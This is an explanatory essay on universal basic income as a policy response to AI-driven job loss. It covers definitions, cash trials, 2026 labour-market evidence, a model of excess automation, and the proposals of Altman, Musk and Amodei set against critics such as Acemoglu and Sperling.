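# Universal basic income as a response to AI: its advocates, the trials and the cost

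## What a universal basic income is

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment from the state to every individual, with no means test (a check on whether someone is poor enough to qualify) and no duty to work. Versions of the idea go back at least to 1797, when the political writer Thomas Paine argued for a cash grant to every young adult. In April 1970 the US House of Representatives voted overwhelmingly for a similar policy, a minimum income of $500 per parent and $300 per child, but the bill failed in the Senate (Fleischer and Hemel, 2020, *The Architecture of a Basic Income*). Interest revived in the 2010s. In *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries*, the economists Hoynes and Rothstein (2019) found the phrase "universal basic income" 30 times in the *New York Times* of 2017 and not once before 2014. Since 2016 several leaders of AI companies have proposed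 a UBI, or something like it, for a time when machines do much of today's paid work.

Automation is only one of the reasons people give for a UBI. Others want one because existing benefits shrink so quickly as earnings rise that a job hardly pays, or because those benefits miss many poor people altogether. Someone who wants to make work pay hopes that a UBI will draw more people into jobs. Someone who expects machines to take the jobs may not mind if people work less, and Hoynes and Rothstein point out that such a person might even hope for it. A trial in which people worked slightly less would therefore be evidence against the first person's case for a UBI but have little bearing on the second's.

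### The five features

The usual definition comes from the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an educational charity. Its *About basic income* describes "a periodic cash payment unconditionally delivered to all on an individual basis". This definition has five features: the payment is in cash, regular, individual, universal and unconditional. The purpose of each feature is easiest to see in schemes that lack it.

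Cash lets recipients choose what to buy. Fleischer and Hemel note that recipients of American food assistance (SNAP), by contrast, cannot use it for toilet paper. Regular payments protect people over time, whereas someone who gets a single grant at 21 and invests it badly has nothing to fall back on at 40. But a regular income is less different from a single grant than it seems, because people could turn a UBI into a lump sum if they could borrow freely against their future payments.

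If a payment goes to households instead of individuals, the amount depends on living arrangements. A pilot that enrolled people in the Canadian province of Ontario in 2018 offered up to 16,989 Canadian dollars a year to a single person and up to 24,027 to a couple. Two single recipients who became a couple could lose 9,951 dollars a year between them. The pilot also reduced the payment by 50 cents for each dollar people earned. LSE's *Citizen's Basic Income explainer* concludes that such payments are neither individual nor unconditional.

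If a basic income is not universal, someone has to decide who qualifies and officials have to enforce the rules. The Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes proposed $500 a month for adults who earn under $50,000 and are "working in some way". Fleischer and Hemel observe that under that rule, a person at the limit who earns one more dollar loses $6,000. Restricting eligibility also means that some people who qualify go without the benefit. Only about half of those eligible took up Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the main American cash welfare programme until 1996, and researchers cite stigma as one of the reasons.

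Unconditional means that the state neither tests the recipient's income nor requires them to work. For most of AFDC's history, its income test reduced a family's benefit by a full dollar for each dollar earned above a small allowance. Fleischer and Hemel describe a SNAP work test that requires able-bodied adults without dependents to work or train for at least 80 hours a month to keep their benefits. When jobs are scarce, a rule like that can cut off people who want to work but cannot find a job, unless training places are available. People who propose a UBI as an answer to AI are worried about this situation.

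BIEN's definition does not specify the size of the payment or the source of the money. Hoynes and Rothstein count a payment as a UBI only if a person can live on it without earnings. Their benchmark is $12,000 a year for each adult, a little under the 2017 American poverty line for a non-elderly adult living alone ($12,752). Fleischer and Hemel's proposal of $6,000 a year for every citizen and lawful permanent resident, including children, meets BIEN's definition but not Hoynes and Rothstein's. An unconditional payment large enough to live on is sometimes called a full basic income, and a smaller one a partial basic income.

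Unlike a universal basic income, a guaranteed income pilot is a temporary trial that gives unconditional cash to a chosen group, usually people on low incomes. Stanford Basic Income Lab's *What is Basic Income* also distinguishes payments to all members of a community from payments to selected residents. Most recent American "basic income" schemes are pilots of this kind. A working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), counts at least 122 of them between 2017 and 2025, with more than 40,000 recipients in total.

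### The same money as a negative income tax

A UBI has to be funded, and the tax that funds it changes how much each person gains. For example, a state might pay 12,000 a year to each of three adults who earn 0, 30,000 and 150,000, and fund this with a flat 20% tax on earnings. After tax, the first adult would be 12,000 better off, the second 6,000 better off and the third 18,000 worse off.

| Earnings | Payment | Tax at 20% | Net change |
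|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 0 | +12,000 |
| 30,000 | 12,000 | 6,000 | +6,000 |
| 150,000 | 12,000 | 30,000 | −18,000 |

The scheme pays out 36,000 and collects 36,000 in tax. All three adults receive the payment, but only two receive more than they pay in tax. Someone earning 60,000 would break even, because their tax would equal the payment.

A negative income tax, which the economist Milton Friedman made famous in 1962, guarantees a minimum income and withdraws it gradually as earnings rise. With a guarantee of 12,000 and a withdrawal rate of 20%, a person's tax bill is 20% × (earnings − 60,000), and a negative bill means that the state pays the person. The adult with no earnings has a bill of −12,000, the one earning 30,000 has a bill of −6,000, and the one earning 150,000 owes 18,000. These results are the same as under the UBI because the two formulas are equivalent. If *G* is the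 guarantee, *t* the tax rate and *Y* earnings, the UBI changes a person's income by *G* − *tY*. The negative income tax changes it by −*t*(*Y* − *G*/*t*), which multiplies out to *G* − *tY*.

Fleischer and Hemel run the same exercise with a payment of $6,000 and add a UBI that shrinks as income rises. The result is again identical, and they call such a phase-out "a surtax in sheep's clothing". The equivalence holds only when the rates match, and in practice they often do not. Ontario's pilot withdrew 50 cents of the payment for each dollar earned. At that rate, a guarantee of 12,000 runs out at earnings of 24,000, so the adult earning 30,000 gets nothing.

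Even with matching rates, some things still differ:

- Timing. The simplest negative income tax settles up once a year, through the tax return. A person who loses a job in February may wait many months for help, whereas a UBI keeps arriving.
- Administration. An agency could pay a negative income tax more often, but it would then have to track everyone's income during the year. Fleischer and Hemel would rather have the Social Security Administration send $250 twice a month to each of 314 million people and leave incomes to the tax authority.
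- Stigma. A payment that everyone receives does not mark anyone out as poor. How much this matters is uncertain. The Earned Income Tax Credit, an American wage subsidy that people claim on their tax returns, reaches 80% or more of those eligible, so a payment through the tax system need not put people off. But that credit goes only to workers, and Hoynes and Rothstein say nobody knows how much of its good reputation comes from that.
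- The size of the budget on paper. The UBI in the example pays out 36,000 and the negative income tax only 18,000, although 18,000 moves from the highest earner to the other two either way. (The larger figure is the gross cost and the smaller one the net cost.)

The last of these causes much confusion. The journalist Felix Salmon objected that only 10% of a UBI's spending would reach the poorest tenth of the population. That is true of the payments alone, but Fleischer and Hemel reply that a high earner like Salmon would be tens of thousands of dollars a year worse off once the tax is included.

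The example is also weak as an answer to AI because its tax falls on earnings. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) defines a country's disposable income as after-tax income from capital, human work and AI services, plus a lump-sum transfer such as a UBI. If income from human work shrinks towards zero, the state can keep funding the transfer only by taxing income from the other two sources.

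### How a payment can change work

Economists divide the effect of a payment on work into two parts. The income effect is the change in work that comes from having more money while the pay for an extra hour stays the same, as when a shop worker who receives 1,000 a month gives up the Saturday shift. The substitution effect is the change that comes from an extra hour paying more or less, as when the same worker turns down overtime because a new tax cuts take-home pay from 20 an hour to 16.

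A UBI funded by a tax changes both people's income and how much they keep of each extra hour's pay. The adult on 30,000 is 6,000 richer and keeps less of each extra hour's pay, and both changes favour working less. The adult on 150,000 also keeps less of each extra hour's pay, but is 18,000 poorer, which is a reason to work more.

Hoynes and Rothstein estimate that $12,000 per adult would raise average income by 33% in American single-adult families and by 25% in married couples' families. Based on earlier research, they assume that a 10% rise in income lowers hours of work by 0.5% to 1%. The income effect would therefore reduce hours by roughly 1.6% to 3.3%, before any effect of the taxes. This estimate is modest, but it is based on studies of smaller sums, and people may respond differently once they can live on the payment alone. However, studies of lottery winners, the best evidence on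 this, find that the response stays in proportion to the prize. The estimate also applies only to people who already have jobs.

For someone out of work, the relevant measure is the participation tax rate, the share of gross earnings lost to taxes and withdrawn benefits on taking a job. Suppose an unemployed person gets 800 a month in benefits and finds a job that pays 2,000, with 400 of tax. If the benefits stop, the person loses 1,200 of the 2,000, a rate of 60%. If the 800 were a basic income, the person would keep it and lose only the 400 of tax, a rate of 20%. Finland's 2017–2018 experiment made a change of this kind, which lowered the participation tax rate for full-time work by 23 percentage points, according to *Removing welfare traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2022). A nationwide scheme would lower the rate by less, because the taxes that fund it would also reduce take-home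 pay.

Researchers use randomised trials to find out how people actually behave when they receive the payment. They randomly select some participants to receive it (the treatment group) and compare them with the rest (the control group). Because only chance decided who got the money, a later difference between the groups is probably due to the payment. If 60% of the treatment group and 62% of the control group have jobs a year later, the estimated effect is minus 2 percentage points. Chance can also produce a small difference, so researchers report a confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data. If the interval runs from −5 to +1 points, the data are compatible with no effect. Researchers also track attrition, the share of participants whose outcomes are missing at the end. If people who find jobs stop answering surveys more often in one group than in the other, the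 estimate will be biased.

Drawing lots makes the people who get the payments similar to those who don't, but a trial still differs from a national UBI. Participants know that the money will stop, no one's taxes rise to pay for it, and too few people get it to shift wages or prices. For roughly this reason, Hoynes and Rothstein expected the pilots of the late 2010s to add little. They thought the pilots would mostly measure short-run income effects again, which earlier studies had already measured fairly well.

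### Real schemes against the definition

Many schemes called a universal basic income are not one. The IMF's *What Is Universal Basic Income* (2018) remarked that experiments given this name involved very different interventions. In 2025 BIEN's chair, Sarath Davala, was still making much the same complaint, as BIEN's *How Basic Income Is a Truly Different Approach to Welfare* (2025) records.

Three well-known cash programmes each limit who can receive the money. Finland gave €560 a month to 2,000 people already on unemployment benefits. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial by the American nonprofit OpenResearch, which gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend, which for 2026 is $1,200, including a $200 energy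 relief payment (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026). Recipients must have lived in the state for the whole preceding calendar year, and the division's *Eligibility Requirements* for the 2024 dividend also excluded some people with criminal convictions.

The Marshall Islands, a Pacific state of about 45,000 people, comes closest to having a universal basic income. Its scheme began in November 2025, and RNZ's *Marshall Islands launches first universal basic income scheme to stop outward migration* called it a "world-first". Every citizen who lives in the country can register for an equal quarterly payment. But the planned total of about $800 a year is only about 6% of the average wage of formal employees, according to the IMF's *Republic of the Marshall Islands 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025). The quarterly amount is also not fixed. Johnson (2026), in *Enra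 payments were made at the ECC Gym on March 27*, reports that it fell from about $200 to $160 when registrations jumped, and returned to $200 in May 2026 with World Bank money.

The two broad schemes pay little, and the two with larger monthly payments reached only a selected group for a limited time. Cost is much of the reason. Hoynes and Rothstein find that most proposals and pilots in rich countries either cut the payment below subsistence or restrict who gets it.

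| Scheme | Cash | Regular | Individual | Universal | Unconditional | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2017–2018 | Yes | Monthly, for two years | Yes | No: unemployed people on benefits | Yes | €560 a month |
| OpenResearch study | Yes | Monthly, for three years | Yes | No: people on low incomes | Yes, once in the trial | $1,000 a month |
| Alaska's dividend | Yes | Yearly | Yes | Nearly: long-enough residents, with some exclusions | Yes | $1,200 in 2026 |
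| Marshall Islands | Yes | Quarterly | Yes | Nearly: citizens living in the country | Yes | $160–200 a quarter |

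## The argument from automation, premise by premise

People who propose a UBI as an answer to AI often argue that machines will do the work, so people will need an income that does not come from a job. This argument rests on five premises.

1. AI will permanently lower what many people can earn.
2. Unemployment insurance and retraining cannot replace that income.
3. The economy will produce enough to pay everyone.
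4. Equal, unconditional cash is a better way to share the output than targeted help, public services or public jobs.
5. The payment will not draw people away from work that is still needed.

An economist who expects AI to create as many jobs as it destroys will reject the first premise. Someone who expects mass unemployment may still prefer state jobs for the unemployed to a basic income.

### A displaced minority or most of the workforce

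In the mild version of the argument, AI takes the jobs of a minority or permanently cuts their pay, while most people keep working. The investment bank Goldman Sachs has made an estimate on this scale, that AI could displace one in 11 American workers (Lichtenberg, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, 2026), or about 15 million jobs (PYMNTS, *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs*, 2026).

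In the strong version of the argument, most human labour loses its value. Even people who keep a job would earn little, because no employer would pay them much more than the cost of a machine that does the same work. Elon Musk's prediction that AI and robots will make working "optional" in less than 20 years fits this version. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes a more conditional prediction. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes his view that if AI permanently drives down the demand for labour, "a significant fraction of the labor force" will probably need long-term income support.

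These two versions call for payments of different sizes. In the mild version, a worker who permanently loses a $60,000-a-year job and receives a UBI of $12,000, the benchmark that Hoynes and Rothstein use, loses four-fifths of their income. To replace most of that loss, the state would have to pay everybody $40,000 or $50,000 a year, although ten workers in 11 still earn a living. A UBI can therefore realistically provide a floor under people's incomes, but it will replace only a small part of a typical lost wage. In the strong version, most people have nothing else to live on. A payment at the poverty line would leave them there while machines produced as much as people used to, so anyone who believes this version has to argue for a much larger payment, which taxes on wages could no longer fund.

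### What the job figures of late 2026 show

The American labour market is weak, but it is far from what the strong version of the argument describes. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 and employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, 2026). Forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, and the total is about 1.4% of the 15 million jobs the bank thinks AI could displace.

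The true number could be higher or lower. Goldman counts a layoff only if the company announced it and named AI as the reason, so it misses vacancies companies never fill and teams that shrink as people leave. The bank's own model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in AI-affected industries as of June. But a company can also blame AI for a layoff even if no AI has taken over the work. Andy Challenger, whose outplacement firm also tracks announced cuts, said in April that the money for those roles was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the jobs. His firm's figures don't show a steady rise either. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May, a record and about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October.

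For now, AI is also creating work. Goldman estimates that construction jobs exposed to data centres have grown by 319,000 more since 2022 than the general construction trend would predict. These jobs end once the buildings are complete, and few will suit people laid off from fields such as graphic design.

The damage is easiest to see among people starting their careers. Unemployment is now higher among young tech workers than among tech workers overall. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites an August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly AI-exposed occupations about 19% below its expected level. That month Goldman Sachs still described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) notes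 that by late October the bank reported in a memo that they were reaching finance, telecoms and administrative services.

The premise also requires the losses to be permanent, and the evidence for this is thinner. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that workers of 35 and over suffer most from AI layoffs and that finding a job takes about five weeks longer. Insurance can cover five extra weeks, but people who find new work may still earn less permanently, even when total employment recovers. A 1993 study of displaced workers by Louis Jacobson and colleagues, cited in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), found large and persistent losses of earnings.

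Germany's Federal Employment Agency expects roughly this pattern. Its head, Andrea Nahles, thinks AI could eliminate about 800,000 jobs over the next 15 years, or about 53,000 a year, while a similar number of new ones may appear, as Mureithi (2026) reports in *AI, the Future of Work*. There would then be little or no net loss, but a bank or insurance clerk may not have the skills for the new jobs. Goldman's estimate of one in 11 fits the same pattern, since displaced workers can find other work. Goldman's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, is among those who expect AI to add jobs on balance, according to Sperling in *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*.

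Advocates of early action reply that a labour market can look healthy until shortly before the damage appears. Goldman's Joseph Briggs finds that companies have historically held off on automation layoffs until downturns, so the cuts may come in the next recession. Kirsten Herrmann of Mein Grundeinkommen, a German basic income organisation, wants people to have a secure income before a crisis arrives. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published by the Washington think tank Equitable Growth in November 2026, likewise argues that uncertainty about the pace of job loss is no excuse for failing to help workers now.

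Forecasts of AI capability strengthen this reply. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If it does, the job figures of 2023–2026 are a poor guide to the 2030s. It is less clear how quickly employers would adopt such AI. In the survey that Goldman cites, only 25% of American workplaces use AI, up just 0.4 percentage points from the previous reading.

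However, a government could prepare for mass unemployment without paying everyone now. It could register every resident, test the payment system and pass a law under which payments start once employment falls below a set level. Starting payments now needs a further justification, such as the insecurity of people who are already poor.

### Insurance and retraining

Unemployment insurance pays part of a former wage for a limited time while the recipient looks for another job. That works for a temporary gap, but it doesn't solve the problem if no comparable job exists when the benefit runs out. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* (Monroe, 2026) concludes that sweeping displacement would require other policies. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) calls the United States' existing safety net for the jobless "especially stingy" and proposes that labour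 unions run a rebuilt system of benefits and retraining.

More than 60 years ago, US lawmakers set up Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. The programme failed to reach many of them, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), which recommends that help for workers displaced by AI come quickly and match the scale of the disruption. A similar programme for AI would also need a way to decide whose job AI took. This would be difficult for graduates, who have no layoff notice to show if AI led a company not to advertise the job they would have applied for. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* avoids having to identify the cause, because it proposes a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason.

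Wage insurance covers a different loss, the lower pay in the next job. Suppose someone who earned $5,000 a month can find only a job that pays $3,500. A scheme that covers half the difference would add $750 a month, usually for a year or two. The person still gains by taking the job, and no money goes to people who lost nothing. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, by Litan at the Brookings Institution, sets out the details and cost of another insurance scheme for workers whose jobs AI threatens. But wage insurance pays nothing to someone who finds no job, or to a 22-year-old who has never earned a wage.

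If automation displaces only a minority of workers, the premise that insurance cannot replace their lost income is doubtful. A generous scheme could replace much of it, at least for some years, and existing schemes fall short partly because governments chose to make them small. The premise is much more plausible in the strong version of the argument, in which most people lose their income, because insurance relies on many earners to cover the losses of a few.

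### Enough output, and customers to buy it

If firms replace people with machines because the machines are cheaper, total output need not fall, so it may seem obvious that the economy could pay everyone. It isn't quite. Automation can push workers out without raising productivity much, which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so" automation. A country could then have many people without work and little extra output to share among them. Lichtenberg thinks that AI so far looks more like an investment boom than a productivity revolution. (Whether a government could collect enough of the gains in tax is a separate problem.)

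The futurist Martin Ford worries instead about consumer demand. Wages are the main source of consumers' purchasing power, and Ford argues that if jobs no longer provide it, the economy will need another way to sustain demand (Mureithi, 2026, *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*). People who lose their jobs spend less, so the businesses they bought from lose revenue and may lay off staff in turn, even though they can produce more than before. A basic income would sustain demand by giving people money to spend whether or not they have a job.

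This argument has a gap, because money that stops going to workers goes to somebody else, mostly to the owners of firms and machines. Demand falls only if the owners spend or invest less of it than the workers would have spent. That is plausible, since owners tend to spend a smaller share of their income, but in 2026 companies around the world are investing more than $1 trillion in AI, which adds strongly to demand. Ford's argument also supports any transfer to people who will spend the money, including unemployment benefits and wage insurance, so it gives little reason to pay everyone the same.

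### Why firms might automate more than is good for them

If firms can see that layoffs will cost them customers, it is natural to expect them to hold back. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas built a model to find out whether they would. Several identical firms sell to the same customers, and each decides what share *a* of its tasks to hand to AI. Each automated task costs one worker a job. The outcome depends on four numbers:

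- *s* is what a firm saves per automated task, the wage minus the cost of the AI.
- *l* is the spending that the whole sector loses per automated task, because the worker who lost the job buys less.
- *N* is the number of firms.
- *k* is the friction, which measures how quickly further tasks get harder to automate.

If the wage is 1 and an AI costs 0.5 per task, then *s* = 0.5. If workers spend half their pay in the sector and displaced workers recover a fifth of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, then *l* = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. This example assumes four firms and a friction of *k* = 1.

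A firm that automates one more task saves *s* = 0.5. The sector loses *l* = 0.4 in sales, but the *N* = 4 firms share the market equally, so the firm that automated loses only 0.1. It keeps automating until the friction on the next task, *k* × *a*, equals the remaining gain of 0.4. It therefore automates (*s* − *l*/*N*)/*k* = 0.4 of its tasks. If the four firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of 0.4 and stop at (*s* − *l*)/*k* = 0.1.

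The firms cannot get from 0.4 to 0.1 by each making sensible decisions on its own. The table uses the model's profit formula to show how one firm's profit per job differs from what it would be if no firm automated, as a percentage of the wage.

| | Other three automate 0.1 | Other three automate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 0.1 | +0.5% | −8.5% |
| This firm automates 0.4 | +5.0% | −4.0% |

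Whatever the other three do, this firm is 4.5 points better off at 0.4. All four reason the same way and end up at −4%, which is worse than if none had automated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back would not solve it, because each firm would gain by breaking the promise.

In the model, a UBI adds a fixed amount to customers' spending regardless of what firms do. If it raises each firm's profit by 6% of a wage per job, every figure in the table goes up by 6 points, and the firms end at +2% instead of −4%. But automating 0.4 of its tasks still earns a firm 4.5 points more than automating 0.1, in both columns, so firms still choose 0.4 even though 0.1 is still best for them jointly. The payment deals with Ford's problem, since it props up demand and gives people something to live on, but it does not slow the layoffs. It could even speed them up slightly, because if the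 higher profits attracted a fifth firm, each firm would bear a smaller part of the lost demand and would automate 0.42 of its tasks.

Wage insurance works differently because only displaced workers receive it. If they recovered 60% of their lost pay instead of 20%, *l* would fall to 0.2. The joint optimum would rise to 0.3 and firms would automate 0.45, so the gap would halve, from 0.3 to 0.15. Firms would automate slightly more than before, but each layoff would do less damage. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose closing the gap completely with a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that the firm imposes on its rivals. With 20% recovery, the tax would be 0.3 and would reduce each firm's automation to 0.1.

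They add that the result "should not be read as a verdict on all UBI designs". It holds for a payment whose total does not depend on how much firms automate. If a UBI grew as wages shrank, it would replace some of the lost spending and presumably work partly like wage insurance.

The model also calls for caution because it has one sector, one period and identical firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that these simplifications make the problem look smaller than it is. But in the basic version, output is fixed and the price falls when spending falls, so customers get the same goods for less money, a gain that the figures for profits and wages leave out. The rate of 0.1 maximizes the firms' joint profits but may not be best for society. A planner who also cared about workers' incomes would want less automation, while one who counted the lower prices might want more. Evidence for the model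 would be profits that fall during mass layoffs, but displacement has not reached the scale at which that would show up, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas claim only to have found a vulnerability rather than a crisis.

### Equal cash or targeted help

Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made one of the best-known cases against a UBI in *Why Universal Basic Income might not be the answer* (2019). He grants that a UBI would be better than mass impoverishment, but denies that these are the only options. His first objection is cost. Paying $1,000 a month to each of 327 million Americans would cost about $4 trillion a year, close to the entire federal budget of 2018. Howard, in *UBI*, replies that this is the gross cost, and that the net cost could be a sixth of it, depending on the taxes. Acemoglu rightly calls it a terrible idea to abolish all other programmes to pay for a UBI, but Howard points out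 that few advocates want to do so.

The objection about targeting is harder to answer. In a debate that Varoufakis (2021) published as *Is Universal Basic Income a good idea?*, Acemoglu argued that giving $1,000 a month to people above the median income does nothing about poverty, and that the state could use that money to guarantee the poorest adults perhaps $2,000 a month. Brookings, in *Workforce policy for the age of AI*, also favours targeting, because it expects AI to affect workers unevenly.

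How much targeting saves depends on how fast the payment shrinks as people earn. Acemoglu's 2019 alternative would pay only people with incomes below $1,000 a month. If it guarantees $1,000 to someone with no earnings and stops at earnings of $1,000, someone who took a part-time job for $900 might be no better off, which is the same flaw as in AFDC's income test. Acemoglu recognised the problem in the 2021 debate and proposed subsidising low earnings so that people still gain from working. That is a reasonable fix, but it costs money and brings the scheme closer to a UBI combined with a tax.

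Three practical replies to Acemoglu remain, on take-up, stigma and speed. Targeted programmes miss people who qualify. AFDC missed about half of those eligible, and Trade Adjustment Assistance missed many displaced workers. The economist Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, argued in the debate that safety nets trap some of the people who use them, leave out millions in insecure jobs or unpaid care work, and humiliate claimants in social security offices. Speed may matter most for AI. If companies delay layoffs until a recession, as Briggs's research suggests, benefit offices could face millions of new claims within months, while a payment that already goes to everyone would continue. A targeted programme can avoid each of these problems, though. The Earned Income Tax Credit, which Acemoglu wants to expand, is targeted and reaches most of those eligible.

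Acemoglu's remaining objection is that a UBI would distract from other policies. In 2019 he saw no evidence that work would disappear any time soon, and he compared UBI proposals to the "bread and circuses" of the Roman Empire. He wanted governments to create good jobs and, in the 2021 debate, to steer technology away from excessive automation. His claim about work still fits the November 2026 unemployment figure, but further progress in AI could overturn it more easily than the rest of his case. That would also weaken the case for targeting, because if nearly everyone had lost their earnings, a programme for people without earnings would pay nearly everyone.

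Gene Sperling, who advised Democratic presidents on economic policy, would choose creating jobs over a basic income even if AI caused mass unemployment. In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) argues that supporters of equal payments undervalue the purpose and social contact people get from work, and overlook the power that full employment gives workers to bargain for higher wages. Payments to everyone could also use up the money for job creation, when areas such as care have plenty of unmet need.

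Sperling's main precedent is the New Deal. In 1933, with unemployment at 24.9%, Franklin Roosevelt's aides told him that cheques could be much cheaper than work programmes, which had to house, feed and supervise people. Roosevelt chose the work programmes. Sperling cites research in which participants in one, the Civilian Conservation Corps, lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives. This is evidence that public jobs can do lasting good, but it doesn't show what the same people would have gained from an equal sum in cash. Sperling also points to the worse health and higher mortality of the long-term unemployed. But they usually lose their income along with their job, so it is hard to know how much of the harm a basic income would prevent.

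Varoufakis draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the value of useful work. Much of it, such as caring for relatives, happens outside the labour market, and an unconditional income would let more people do it. He still wants a jobs guarantee and a strong safety net alongside the payment. Equal cash payments are a poor substitute for some services, because a person with a severe illness may need care that costs far more than $1,000 a month. Many defenders of a UBI accept this, and for them the dispute is how to divide a limited budget between cash, services and jobs.

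### Work that people still need to do

Cash trials mostly bear on the last premise, that people who receive the money will keep doing the work that is needed. How much this premise matters depends on how far automation has gone. In the mild version, people still produce most of what everyone consumes. If they worked 2% or 3% less, in line with Hoynes and Rothstein's estimate, output and the tax base that funds the payment would both shrink. In the strong version, a fall in hours would hardly matter in most occupations, because machines would do the work anyway, but it could still matter in the few where people remained essential. If nursing were one of these and too many nurses left, hospitals would have to raise their pay.

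Some advocates want the payments to start before the jobs disappear. People would then receive a UBI while employers still needed nearly all of them, which is when a fall in work would do the most harm. Trials in ordinary labour markets are therefore fairly good evidence about the early years of such a scheme, apart from the effects of its taxes, but they cannot show how people would live on the money once there were few jobs to go back to.

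## Technology leaders who have argued for cash payments

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei want different things, though press lists often present them as supporters of the same idea. Knight, for example, writes on BIEN's website that leaders of AI companies "see a need for basic income". In 2016 Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected a national basic income, but he now prefers to give people a share of AI's wealth or computing power. Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, promises a high income instead of a basic one. Amodei would first try to keep people in work, and would pay long-term support only if that failed.

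| | What would trigger the payment | Size | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2016 | Technology eliminates traditional jobs and creates great wealth | Enough to live on, no figure | Not stated |
| Musk, April 2026 | Unemployment caused by AI | "High", no figure | The federal government, from an unstated source |
| Amodei, June 2026 | A large and permanent fall in demand for labour | Not stated | Taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains |

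None of the three gives an amount. Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who ran for US president in 2020 on a promise of basic income, proposed $1,000 a month.

### Altman's study

In January 2016 Sam Altman was president of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and had co-founded OpenAI the month before. In *Basic Income* (2016), he offered to fund a study of "giving people enough money to live on with no strings attached". He was fairly confident that the United States would one day have "some version of this at a national scale", because technology would keep eliminating traditional jobs while creating new wealth.

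Only part of his case depends on automation. He also thought that real equality of opportunity was impossible without a guaranteed income, and that existing benefits involved too much bureaucracy.

Altman wanted to pay a group of Americans for five years to see whether they would play video games or create new things, whether they would be happy, and whether they would produce more economic value than they received. These questions mostly concern the last premise of the argument from automation, that recipients will keep doing needed work. Altman expected a national scheme because he thought AI would permanently lower what people earn, and the answers could not show whether it will.

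He was also interested in selecting some participants at random and others because they were talented and driven but came from poor backgrounds. Researchers could have learned little from the second group about how most people behave. The OpenResearch trial, which grew out of the post, instead enrolled people on low incomes and assigned the larger payment at random.

Altman left out the effect of a national scheme on the cost of living, a question he called "obviously important" but which a small trial could not have measured. Ten years later, Musk's case for cash payments centred on prices.

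### From basic income to "universal high income"

In November 2016 Elon Musk told CNBC there was a "pretty good chance" that automation would lead to a universal basic income. By November 2023 he was talking about a "universal high income" instead, and that December he wrote on X that a good AI future would bring a high income, "not basic". The Observer noted that he did not explain the difference between the two.

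Musk returned to the subject repeatedly in 2026. On 17 April (the date given in the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots*), he called for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" as the best response to AI unemployment. In June he wrote that it would be better "just to send money directly to the people from the Treasury" (Mullick, 2026, *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy*). He repeated the call for cheques in a July interview with *The Economist*.

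Barrington (2026) points out in *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington* that Musk gave no amount, eligibility rules, source of funds, timetable or draft law in that interview. It is also unclear how much unemployment would trigger the payments, or how anyone would establish that AI had caused it.

At the White House with President Trump on 29 September, Musk predicted an age of abundance in which everyone would have better medical care than he has now. A reporter called out that people without a job wouldn't. Musk answered that jobs had always changed (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*). This is an odd reply from someone who expects work to become optional, because if jobs only change, as they did when computers replaced rooms full of clerks, most people will find new ones and won't need a high income from the state.

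### Musk's argument about prices

Musk says that large payments to everyone would not cause inflation, because AI and robots will increase output by far more than the money supply grows. His argument relies on a standard relation in economics, in which the price level equals the money supply, multiplied by the number of times each dollar is spent in a year, divided by output. If the money supply rises by half while output doubles, and people spend each dollar as often as before, prices fall by a quarter. Musk expects deflation, a general fall in prices. He says "you simply won't be able to" expand the money supply as fast as output (Fortune, 2026).

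The arithmetic is sound, but the output has to come before the payments or at the same time. Barrington puts the rise in American consumer prices at 3.4%, so deflation has not begun. If the government created money today to pay everyone a high income, people would have far more to spend on roughly the same quantity of goods.

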